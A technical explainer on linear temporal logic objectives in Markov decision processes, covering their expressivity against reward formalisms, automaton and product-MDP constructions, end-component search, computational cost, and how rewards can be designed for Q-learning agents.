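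An agent needs only finite memory to maximize the probability of satisfying an LTL formula in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The usual method builds an automaton from the formula and runs it alongside the environment, and the agent chooses each action based on the current states of both. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) cites a theorem that a policy of this form can achieve the highest satisfaction probability in the original environment. For a ∧ X b, the automaton has to record only whether the agent has yet to start, has taken a, has taken a and then b, or has made a mistake.

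*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) gives another small example. The agent should take one action in its starting state before it has visited a certain other state, and a different action afterwards. No stationary policy can do this in the original environment. If we split the starting state into "before the visit" and "after the visit", a stationary policy can choose a different action in each.

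Finite memory is not always enough if the logic itself discounts late events. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) describes a task in which an agent spends a random number of steps in one state and then decides how long to wait in the next. The longer the first stay, the longer the agent should wait, so it needs a counter with no upper limit.

### Differences that the value ignores

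J depends only on the probability that a trajectory satisfies the formula, not on how early it does so. If the warehouse robot moves out from the aisle only one time in a hundred, it takes 200 steps on average to reach either the shelf or the wet patch. A robot that goes straight there takes two steps, but J = 0.9 for both.

J also does not measure how often the robot reaches its goal during a run. One visit to the shelf satisfies F shelf just as well as a hundred. Even G F dock puts no limit on the time between visits. A robot that returns to the dock at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies that formula as fully as one that returns every four steps.

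The margin of success or failure does not affect the score either. A robot that passes a centimetre from the wet patch satisfies G ¬hazard, and so does one that stays several metres away. If a formula joins ten requirements with "and", a trajectory that meets nine of them scores 0, the same as one that meets none. Once the robot has touched the wet patch, its score for G ¬hazard is 0 whatever it does next, which can affect its later behaviour.

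A designer can put some of these preferences into the formula. For example, a robot that takes 200 steps fails "reach the shelf within ten steps". But a robot that arrives at step two then gets the same score as one that arrives at step ten, and one that arrives at step eleven gets nothing.

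## What can LTL express that rewards cannot, and the reverse?

LTL and rewards overlap in what they can express, but some LTL formulas rank policies in a way that no discounted Markov reward can match, and some very simple rewards produce rankings that no LTL formula can. Subramani and colleagues prove both claims with environments of one to four states.

### Comparing objectives by the orderings they produce

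In Subramani and colleagues' terms, a formalism is a way of writing objectives, such as LTL or Markov rewards, and a policy ordering is an objective's ranking of all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ordering of the stationary policies that Y can. A single ordering that Y can produce and X can't, in a single finite environment, refutes this. If X and Y can each produce an ordering that the other can't, they are incomparable.

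The paper compares the expressiveness of 17 formalisms and settles all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself. LTL ranks near the bottom because each of the other 16 can express some objective that LTL cannot. For five of them, the reverse is also true, which makes them incomparable with LTL: discounted Markov rewards, discounted reward machines, limit-average rewards, and two extensions of Markov rewards. One extension, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over the actions. The other applies an arbitrary function to the policy's expected discounted sum of rewards.

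The remaining 11 formalisms can express everything that LTL can. The simplest assigns each trajectory a real number and ranks policies by its expected value. LTL is the special case in which the number is always 0 or 1.

Another of the 11 looks much more like an ordinary reward. It adds up discounted Markov rewards along each trajectory, applies a freely chosen function to the sum, and takes the expected value. This is as expressive as assigning numbers to trajectories directly. If the n possible transitions have the rewards 0 to n − 1 and the discount is below 1/n, no two trajectories have the same sum. The function can therefore recover the whole trajectory from the sum, as we read the digits of a decimal fraction, and check whether the formula is true. Subramani and colleagues concede that the proof needs infinite precision. In the warehouse, with its 48 conceivable transitions, the discount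 would have to be below 1/48, and a standard 64-bit number could hold only about nine transitions before rounding destroys the rest.

### Four orderings that separate LTL from rewards

Four small examples separate LTL from the three common kinds of reward. The table shows which formalisms can produce each ordering. Markov rewards and reward machines use a constant discount below 1.

| Ordering | LTL | Markov reward | Reward machine | Limit-average reward |
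|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving a state is best, and all policies that might leave it tie | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two policies that alternate between two actions tie, and both beat the two that repeat one action | yes | no | yes | no |
| Three deterministic policies, each strictly better than the next | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One of two routes to the same final state is better | yes | yes | yes | no |

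The ordering in the first row comes from the jump in the value of G ¬sA in the two-state environment, where α is the probability of leaving s0 at each step. No discounted reward can reproduce that jump. Suppose every reward has absolute value at most c. The rewards from step T onwards then change the total by at most γ^T c / (1 − γ), which is tiny when T is large. For any such T, the agent is very unlikely to leave s0 before step T if α is small enough. The value therefore approaches its value at α = 0 as α shrinks. If all policies with α above 0 have the same value v, the policy with α = 0 must also have value v. The same argument applies to a reward machine, because it has finitely many states and so its rewards are also bounded. Limit-average rewards can reproduce the jump. If the agent earns 1 per step in s0 and 0 elsewhere, its long-run average is 1 if it never leaves s0 and 0 if it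 is certain to leave eventually.

For the second row, take an environment with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a and b. Both actions always lead to the other state, and the agent starts in either state with probability 1/2. Write "ab" for the policy that takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, and likewise for aa, ba and bb. The formula

(a → X b) ∧ (b → X a)

is true for ab and ba and false for aa and bb. It doesn't need a G in front, because the agent has visited both states after two steps and a deterministic stationary policy only repeats itself from then on. This ordering is an "exclusive or": exactly one of the two states should get action a.

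Suppose that a Markov reward produced the same ordering. At every step the agent is in each state with probability 1/2, so the value of a policy is half the sum of its rewards in states 1 and 2, divided by 1 − γ. The policies ab and aa differ only in state 2, so ranking ab above aa requires b to have a higher reward than a in that state. The policies ba and bb also differ only in state 2, but ranking ba above bb requires a to have the higher reward there, which is a contradiction. Limit-average rewards fail for the same reason, because the average is also half the sum of the two rewards. A reward machine can produce the ordering by storing the last action and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next one is different.

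Rewards can rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, as in the third row, but an LTL formula cannot. In an environment with one state and the actions a, b and c, a reward of 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c ranks "always a" above "always b" and "always b" above "always c". Without chance, a formula gives each policy a value of 0 or 1, so it can sort the three policies into at most two groups. Chance in the environment can provide values in between. If a coin in the environment comes up heads at step 1 with probability 1/2, the formula a ∨ (b ∧ X heads) gives the three policies the values 1, 1/2 and 0. But this makes the success of b depend on an irrelevant coin, which is unlikely to be what a designer means by "b is second best".

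In the last row, the agent starts in s0, goes through either sA or sB, and then stays in sC forever. Both F sA and a Markov reward of 1 for the transition from s0 to sA rank the route through sA higher. Under any limit-average reward, the two routes tie, because the long-run average depends only on the reward for staying in sC.

The extension that applies a function to the expected discounted sum has a different weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish between policies with the same expected sum. In the one-state environment, a stationary policy has a value of 1 under the formula F a ∧ F b ∧ F c if it takes each of the three actions with positive probability, and 0 otherwise. If a, b and c earn 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always takes b has the same expected discounted sum as one that takes each action a third of the time. Any function of that sum therefore gives the two policies the same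 value, although only the second satisfies the formula, which it does almost surely. Subramani and colleagues show that no other choice of rewards avoids the problem.

Conversely, that extension can set a threshold, treating all policies that reach the shelf with probability at least 0.5 as equally good and all others as equally bad. LTL can't do this, because it always ranks a probability of 0.9 above one of 0.5. Neither can any other formalism that ranks policies by the expected value of a number assigned to each trajectory. If a policy that certainly succeeds ties with one that succeeds half the time, success and failure must have the same number.

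### How far the comparison reaches

Subramani and colleagues compare entire orderings because an agent often fails to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the others matters. A weaker test is enough for someone who only needs the right policy to rank first. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes a software tool for learning from formulas, calls a reward scheme valid if the best policies under the reward are also best for the original objective. By that standard, several of the differences disappear. A Markov reward of 1 for every step in s0 makes the agent stay there. A reward for taking a in state 1 and b in state 2 makes it alternate, and this reward's only failure is that it doesn't treat the opposite alternation as equally good.

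Some differences remain even under the weaker test. In the one-state environment, every optimal stationary policy for F a ∧ F b ∧ F c chooses actions at random. But every discounted Markov reward there has an optimal policy that always takes the same action, which violates the formula.

The comparison covers only stationary policies. Its negative results still hold if we also allow policies that depend on history, since an ordering of all policies contains an ordering of the stationary ones. LTL therefore remains incomparable with the same five formalisms. But four of the 11 formalisms that can express LTL may no longer be able to, because they evaluate a policy only by the expected number of times it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. Two history-dependent policies can have the same weighted counts but make the transitions in a different order. Subramani and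 colleagues leave this question open.

The constant discount matters more. If the discount could vary by transition and could equal 1, a Markov reward could reproduce the jump that separated LTL from discounted rewards. With no discounting and a penalty of 1 for leaving s0, a policy's value is minus the probability that it ever leaves s0. That value is 0 if α = 0 and −1 for every α above 0.

The state space is also fixed. If the designer adds the last action to the state, a Markov reward function can reward a change of action, just as the reward machine does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) has the same restriction. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each definition, it identifies tasks that no Markov reward can express, including the exclusive-or ordering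 that Subramani and colleagues adapted. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. The algorithms assume a finite environment that the designer knows exactly.

LTL does not solve all the problems that Abel and colleagues found with rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes one of their examples, which ranks one policy above another although the two differ only in a state that neither reaches. Both policies produce the same trajectories, so they have the same value under any reward or LTL formula.

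These expressivity results don't measure how hard it is to find a good policy. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable in general, and they leave the trade-off between expressivity and tractability to future work. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that rewards have historically been used in large part for their computational advantages rather than for what they can express. A formalism that can express a task is of little use without an algorithm for it, which is why so much work on LTL translates formulas into rewards.

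### Which axiom does an LTL objective break?

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Several researchers have tried to say exactly when this is true. They start from the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. A person's preferences between lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some number assigned to outcomes if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

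- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they tie.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture is worse.

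The theorem says nothing about rewards for single steps. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and Bowling and colleagues each add axioms about time. The additions differ slightly, but all three papers arrive at Markov rewards with a discount that can depend on the transition. Bowling and colleagues need only one extra axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when we put the same transition t in front of two possible futures. The difference between their values must change by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. If u(h) is the value of a future h, this amounts to

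u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for some reward r(t). They prove that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

An LTL objective satisfies the four axioms about lotteries, because the satisfaction probability is the expected value of a number, 1 or 0, assigned to each trajectory. The jump in the two-state environment doesn't violate continuity, because that axiom is about mixing lotteries. Suppose an agent randomizes once at the start, leaving s0 immediately with probability 0.001 and otherwise staying forever. Its value for G ¬sA is 0.999, close to 1 as continuity requires. An agent that risks leaving at every step is not a mixture of this kind, so continuity doesn't require its value, which is 0, to be close to 1.

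Whether an LTL objective breaks the fifth axiom depends on the formula. The alternation formula breaks it. The futures a, b, a, b, … and b, a, b, a, … both satisfy the formula, so the difference between their values is 0. If we put an a in front of each, the first becomes a, a, b, a, …, which violates the formula, while the second becomes a, b, a, b, …, which satisfies it. The difference is now 1, and multiplying 0 by any factor cannot give 1. The axiom fails because whether b is the right action depends on the action before it, which a Markov reward does not take into account.

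F goal and G ¬hazard don't violate the axiom. For F goal, give a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal, with a discount of 1 before that and 0 afterwards. The expected return then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. G ¬hazard works the same way, with a penalty for reaching the hazard. The only obstacle to expressing these formulas with ordinary discounted rewards is that the discount must be constant and below 1.

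An LTL objective can satisfy the equation above and still have no Markov reward whose sum represents it. G F dock is an example. Adding a transition to the start of a future doesn't change whether the robot visits the dock infinitely often, so the equation holds with γ(t) = 1 and r(t) = 0 for every transition. But with those rewards, every trajectory has the same sum. Because the equation only relates a future to the same future with one more step in front, it determines the value of an infinite trajectory only if the distant part eventually stops mattering, and for G F dock only the distant part matters.

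Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that violate the axioms are reasonable. Those that violate the fifth axiom seem to be, since "take turns" is an ordinary request. LTL offers no way around the four lottery axioms, however. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. LTL's satisfaction probability also puts every policy on a single scale, so someone who thinks safety and speed can't be traded against each other gains nothing in this respect by writing a formula instead of a reward.

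### Counting, possibility and several trajectories

Some requirements are beyond LTL even though they have nothing to do with degrees of success. One of the simplest is "p is true at every even step", with no restriction on the odd steps. The obvious attempt is

p ∧ G(p → X X p)

This formula requires p to be true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but if p is true at step 1, it must also be true at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on. The formula therefore rejects some trajectories that meet the requirement.

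Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula can express the requirement that p is true at every even step. Consider trajectories on which p is false at exactly one step. They meet the requirement if that step is odd and violate it if that step is even. Wolper showed that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such trajectories whose failure comes after step n. A formula with ten X operators can't distinguish a failure at step 1,000 from one at step 1,001, so it gets one of them wrong.

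A finite automaton needs only two states to check that p holds at every even step, one for even steps and one for odd steps. The conditions on infinite sequences that finite automata can recognise are called omega-regular, and they include everything LTL can express. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Mungojerrie* are both about this larger class. A designer who prefers LTL can often express such a condition by adding a label. If the labelling function marks the even steps, G(even → p) is enough. This again adds memory to the state, in this case a single bit.

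Omega-regular objectives share LTL's other limits. Each trajectory still either satisfies the condition or doesn't, so they can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. As the 2018 paper notes, they also concern long-term behaviour rather than how often the agent collects a reward. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines omega-regular objectives with rewards, so that a designer can state a condition on the whole trajectory and also reward some ways of meeting it more than others. Its learning algorithm gets within a chosen error of the best value for these combined objectives. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead translates omega-regular conditions into average rewards, using an automaton to supply the memory that the environment's states lack.

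LTL and automata both have trouble expressing requirements about what is possible. For example, a designer may want the robot to always be able to reach the exit, whether or not it ever goes there. The formula F exit is too strong because it requires the robot to go there. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that "linear" in LTL means that the logic considers a single sequence of time points. Suppose a robot waits at the dock forever in each of two buildings, and the way to the exit is open in one and locked in the other. The trajectory is the same in both, so every formula about the robot's positions has the same truth value in both, even though only the building with the open route meets the requirement.

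Branching-time logics deal with this by describing the tree of all possible futures. In computation tree logic, the non-probabilistic relative of PCTL, the formula `AG EF exit` means that from every point on every path, some continuation leads to the exit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies requirements of this kind as "modal" tasks. It shows that Markov rewards can't express some modal tasks, some multi-objective tasks, and some risk-sensitive tasks.

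A designer who knows the environment can again work around the problem. An algorithm can find all the states from which the exit is reachable and label them "open", and the formula G open then expresses the requirement. The designer has to repeat this calculation for each new building, and for the same building after somebody locks a door. An agent that is still learning its environment doesn't know which states to label "open", and that is when a formula about possibility would be most useful.

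Finally, an LTL formula can't express requirements that compare one trajectory with another, such as "an observer who sees only the robot's route can't tell what it is carrying" or "the robot treats all customers alike". A simpler example shows why the probability of satisfying a formula can't capture such requirements either. Suppose a robot may turn left or right at the start but must turn the same way on every run, so that people know what to expect. Always turning left and always turning right are both acceptable policies, but tossing a coin is not. If a formula is true of both the left-hand and the right-hand trajectory, the coin-tossing policy satisfies it with probability one. If the formula is false of either trajectory, the acceptable policy that produces that trajectory satisfies it with probability zero.

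Subramani and colleagues use the same three policies to show that regularised reinforcement learning can express a ranking that no assignment of numbers to single trajectories can. When left and right earn equal rewards, adding a penalty for random choices makes the coin-tossing policy rank last. Logicians have instead extended LTL to HyperLTL, which adds variables that stand for whole trajectories. A HyperLTL formula can require that any two runs of the robot begin with the same turn.

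## How is the satisfaction probability computed?

Anyone who knows an environment's transition probabilities can compute the highest satisfaction probability that any policy achieves, and find a policy that achieves it. The standard method reduces the problem to reaching certain states. It translates the formula into an automaton and runs the automaton in step with the environment, so that each combined state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. It then finds the sets of combined states in which the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula, and computes the highest probability of reaching one of them. Simulating trajectories isn't enough, because a formula such as G F dock depends on what happens after any simulation stops.

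### From formula to automaton

Take the formula G F a ∧ G ¬h, where a means "at a charger" and h means "in the pit". A Büchi automaton for this formula needs only two states, "safe" and "failed", and starts in "safe". At each step it reads the labels that hold and follows these rules:

- In "safe", if h holds, it moves to "failed".
- In "safe", if a holds and h doesn't, it stays in "safe" through an accepting transition.
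- In "safe", if neither holds, it stays in "safe" through an ordinary transition.
- In "failed", it stays there whatever the labels are.

The automaton accepts a trajectory if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Here are its first six moves on one trajectory:

| Step | Labels | Move | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | safe → safe | no |
| 1 | a | safe → safe | yes |
| 2 | none | safe → safe | no |
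| 3 | a | safe → safe | yes |
| 4 | h | safe → failed | no |
| 5 | a | failed → failed | no |

The visit to a charger at step 5 no longer counts, and neither will any later one. If the robot had avoided the pit and kept returning to a charger at every odd step, the automaton would have accepted.

Longer formulas need a systematic translation. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) gives one that rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trajectory must satisfy. F a becomes "true" after a step with a and otherwise stays F a. G ¬h becomes "false" after a step with h and otherwise stays G ¬h. X φ becomes φ. Each rewritten formula is a state of the automaton, and there are only finitely many, because each is an and/or combination of parts of the original.

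If a formula contains no G and has negation only in front of atomic propositions, it is true if and only if rewriting eventually turns it into "true". But G F a stays equivalent to itself after every step, whether or not a holds, so the automaton also needs accepting transitions. For G(call → F dock), the automaton tracks one current obligation to visit the dock and puts newer ones on hold. When the robot meets the current obligation, the automaton takes an accepting transition and starts tracking those on hold. If it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, every call is eventually followed by a visit to the dock.

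### The product of environment and automaton

The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a state s' with its usual probability, and the automaton reads the labels of s' and updates q. A transition of the product is accepting if the corresponding automaton transition is accepting.

Suppose a robot starts at a fork and can take either of two routes. Route 1 leads to charger A1 with probability 0.9 and into a pit otherwise. From A1 the robot drives to corridor B1 and back, forever and without risk. Route 2 leads to charger A2 with probability 0.99 and into the pit otherwise. From A2 the robot drives to corridor B2, but on each trip back it falls into the pit with probability 0.001. A robot that falls into the pit climbs out and continues at A1.

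The environment has six states and the automaton has two, which makes 12 pairs, eight of which can occur. The circuit between A1 and B1 appears twice. A robot that has never been in the pit moves between (A1, safe) and (B1, safe), while one that has been in the pit moves between (A1, failed) and (B1, failed). The robot's positions are the same in both versions, but only a robot that has never been in the pit can still satisfy the formula.

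According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, most methods for learning LTL objectives also build an automaton and a product, and then add a reward.

### Accepting end components

An end component is a set of product states, each with at least one permitted action, where the permitted actions never lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state to any other. Once inside, the agent can stay forever and visit every state in the set infinitely often with probability one. If the end component contains an accepting transition, the agent can therefore satisfy the formula with probability one from there.

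Only end components need checking. If an agent infinitely often takes an action that has a fixed positive chance of leading out of a set, it will leave the set at some point with probability one. So, with probability one, the states and actions that a trajectory repeats forever make up an end component.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis search for such sets by deleting states and actions that cannot belong to one. Adapted to an MDP, the search first splits the product into strongly connected components, the largest sets in which every state can reach every other. It then deletes each action that might lead from one component to another, and each state that has no actions left. It repeats these steps on the remainder until there is nothing more to delete.

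In the example, the search first deletes the fork, because neither of its actions allows a return to it. It also deletes the pit. The states (A2, safe) and (B2, safe) can reach each other, but the only action in B2 might lead to the pit. The search therefore deletes that action, then B2, and then A2, which no longer leads to any remaining state. Two end components remain, one for each version of the circuit between A1 and B1, and only the "safe" version contains an accepting transition. If B2 had a second action that always led back to A2, the search would delete only the risky action, and the circuit between A2 and B2 would also remain.

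The warehouse task G F shelf ∧ G F dock ∧ G ¬hazard has no accepting end component, because every trip to the shelf risks sliding into the hazard.

### The probability of reaching one

Let V(x) be the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component from product state x. It is 1 inside those components. Everywhere else,

V(x) = max over actions u of Σ P(x' | x, u) V(x')

where the sum runs over the possible next states x'. Route 1 gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Route 2 gives 0, because both the pit and the second circuit have the value 0. The best satisfaction probability is therefore 0.9.

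When the agent can return to a state, that state's value depends on itself. Suppose a gate on route 1 jams half the time, so the robot stays at the fork with probability 0.5, reaches A1 with probability 0.45 and falls into the pit with probability 0.05. Value iteration starts with V = 0 outside the accepting end components and applies the equation repeatedly. At the fork this gives 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875 and so on, approaching 0.9. Linear programming finds the limit directly by computing the smallest non-negative values for which V(x) is at least the sum on the right of the equation for every action. Here the condition is V ≥ 0.45 + 0.5V, so the smallest value is 0.9.

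Both methods find the smallest solution, which matters because the equation can have more than one. If the robot may also wait at the fork, the equation becomes V = max(V, 0.45 + 0.5V), and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. A robot that waits forever never reaches a charger, so the correct probability is 0.9.

The best policy maximizes the probability of reaching an accepting end component and, once inside one, keeps returning to an accepting transition. Neither part needs random choices. *Markov decision processes and regular events* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1998) treats a more general problem with several omega-regular conditions, where the reward depends on which of them the trajectory satisfies.

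Route 2 has a value of 0 even though the robot completes 1,000 circuits on average before it falls into the pit. The table gives the probability that the robot reaches a charger and then completes a given number of circuits without falling.

| Circuits | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.364 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.00004 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0 |

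Up to 95 circuits, route 2 is more likely to succeed. Its value is 0 because, as in the two-state environment with G ¬sA, a constant risk makes eventual failure certain. If the risk were exactly zero, the second circuit would be an accepting end component and route 2 would be better, with a value of 0.99. The search for end components depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

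### Automata that need to know the future

The automaton for G F a ∧ G ¬h is deterministic, which means that its current state and the labels always fix its next state. Some formulas, such as F G dock, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Suppose F G dock had one. If the robot stays at the dock, the automaton must eventually take an accepting transition, because staying there forever satisfies the formula. The robot can then leave for one step, return, wait for the next accepting transition, and repeat this forever. The automaton takes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it accepts a robot that leaves the dock infinitely often, which violates the formula.

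A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a trajectory if at least one sequence of choices gives an accepting run. For F G dock, the automaton can stay in a waiting state or jump, at any step, to a state that means "at the dock from now on". After the jump, every step at the dock is accepting, and a step elsewhere ends the run. The right time to jump depends on when the robot will leave the dock for the last time. That can be checked when the whole trajectory is given, but in a product MDP the policy has to choose the automaton's moves before the rest of the trajectory is known.

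*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but only by correctly predicting each next letter. If a fair coin chooses the letters, the true probability of acceptance is 1, because every sequence of letters has a matching sequence of predictions. A policy that has to predict before each toss gets the first n letters right with probability (1/2)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the product gives the value 0. For any nondeterministic Büchi automaton, the value from the product can be lower than the true probability but never higher.

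The traditional solution is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a more complicated acceptance condition. The condition is a list of pairs of sets, and the automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For F G dock, one automaton state is enough, and the condition is that steps away from the dock occur only finitely often. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* that control methods for known MDPs commonly used these automata. Their drawbacks are size and a slower search, since an algorithm may have to look for end components again for each pair.

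Limit-deterministic Büchi automata keep the simpler condition and restrict the nondeterministic choices. They have an initial part without accepting transitions and a deterministic accepting part from which a run can't return. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis used such automata to decide whether any policy has a positive probability of satisfying a formula. However, they don't always give the right probability. For example, an automaton could choose between a "heads" branch and a "tails" branch before a coin toss and be deterministic after that. It would accept both outcomes, but a policy would choose the right branch only half the time.

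Sickert and colleagues found a construction that avoids this error. The initial part of their automaton is also deterministic, except for jumps into the accepting part. Each jump selects a set of subformulas of the form G φ that must hold from then on. Under a finite-memory policy, the trajectory eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves. From then on, the subformulas that hold are fixed with probability one. The policy can wait until then to make the right jump, because delaying it does no harm. In the product, each jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's.

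Sickert and Křetínský give a small example in *MoChiBA*, which describes a software tool based on this construction. The formula is a ∧ X(F G a ∨ F G b). The system starts in a state labelled a. At each step it moves with probability 0.8 to a state labelled b, where it stays forever. A policy that jumps to "always a" at the start will fail, but one that waits for the system to reach the second state and then jumps to "always b" succeeds with probability one.

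Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the product gives the correct highest probability in every finite MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* describes this in terms of a player whose chance of producing an accepting run is not reduced by the automaton's nondeterminism. The class includes deterministic automata and those of Sickert and colleagues, but also others. For example, one such automaton for G F a ∨ G F b stays in its initial state and then commits to either a or b. An opponent who saw the choice could defeat it by producing only the other letter from then on. An MDP's transition probabilities don't depend on this choice, so the policy can wait until it reaches an end component and commit to a letter that will keep occurring there.

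Hahn and colleagues also construct "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs and allow at most two next states at each step. This limit makes little difference when the model is known, but it can help a learning agent, which must find the right choice by trial and error.

### What the computation costs

A formula of length n has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. Making that automaton limit-deterministic can cause a second exponential increase, to around 2^(2^n) states.

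Sickert and colleagues prove that some formulas need this many states. In their example, the trajectory repeatedly presents a list of n-bit codes and must then repeat one code from the list. The automaton has to record which codes were on the list, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets, or more than four billion for n = 5. The length of the formula grows only in proportion to n².

No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove this for deciding whether a formula holds with probability one under every policy. The same limit applies to computing the highest satisfaction probability, because a formula holds with probability one under every policy exactly when the highest satisfaction probability of its negation is zero. Computing the satisfaction probability of a fixed stationary policy is easier because no choices remain. It takes time exponential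 in the length of the formula and polynomial in the number of environment states.

Once the product is built, the remaining steps take time polynomial in its size. Hasanbeig and colleagues give a quadratic time bound for finding the accepting end components. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) notes that the best known bounds for many related problems, including those with Rabin conditions, are quadratic or cubic.

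Typical formulas are far from the worst case, but the choice of automaton can still matter a lot. Sickert and colleagues compared the number of states their translation produces with the numbers produced by two programs for Rabin automata, Rabinizer and ltl2dstar. Each fairness constraint here has the form G F a ∨ F G b and uses different propositions.

| Formula | Limit-deterministic Büchi | Rabinizer | ltl2dstar |
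|---|---|---|---|
| Two fairness constraints joined by "and" | 5 | 13 | 4,385 |
| Three fairness constraints joined by "and" | 9 | 198 | ran out of time or memory |
| (G F a) U (X X X X b) | 16 | 9 | 12 |

Across 359 formulas, their automata had 9,518 states in total and Rabinizer's had 10,616, with two failures each, so the advantage comes mainly from certain kinds of formula.

Smaller automata can make model checking much faster. Sickert and Křetínský tested MoChiBA on a protocol that keeps several processes from using a resource at the same time. With five processes, MoChiBA took 11 seconds to check one conjunction of four G F requirements. PRISM, the most widely used probabilistic model checker, took 572 seconds with Rabinizer's automata, and with its own translation it did not finish within the limits of one hour and 12 GB of memory. Some of the gain may come from MoChiBA's more efficient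 data structures. MoChiBA was slower than PRISM on a formula with six nested X operators, taking 3 seconds while PRISM took less than one.

Environments usually have many more states than automata, and the product can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. If the environment has a million states, each additional automaton state can add a million states to the product.

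## How can a reward-maximising learner pursue an LTL objective?

An agent without access to the transition probabilities can't search for accepting end components, but it can learn from rewards. It has the formula, so it can run the automaton and track its current state in the product MDP. The remaining problem is to choose rewards for product transitions so that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

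Most of the work on this problem uses Q-learning. For every product state x and action u, the agent stores a number Q(x, u), its estimate of the discounted reward that it will collect if it takes u in x and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from x to x' with reward r, it changes the estimate to

(1 − η) Q(x, u) + η (r + γ max Q(x', u'))

where the maximum runs over the actions u' available in x', and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The method is model-free, which means that the agent never estimates a transition probability.

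### Paying for every accepting visit

A Büchi automaton accepts a trajectory with infinitely many accepting transitions, so the obvious reward is 1 for each of them. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses a comparison of two policies to explain why frequency is the wrong thing to reward. Policy A makes an accepting transition at every tenth step and is certain to satisfy the formula. Policy B falls into a trap at the outset half the time and never accepts. The other half of the time, it makes an accepting transition at every step. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.5, so A is better. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sums are

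A: γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 0.54

B: 0.5 (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.5 γ / (1 − γ) = 4.5

Raising γ doesn't help. If we multiply both sums by 1 − γ to keep them finite, A's sum approaches 0.1 and B's approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. These limits are also the long-run average rewards, so B also scores higher under a limit-average reward.

The difference in frequency doesn't have to be so large. In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) compare visits that are sure to happen at every second step with visits that happen at every step but have only probability p of ever starting. By their formula, the second option has the higher value whenever p is above 1 / (1 + γ), which is close to one half when γ is near 1.

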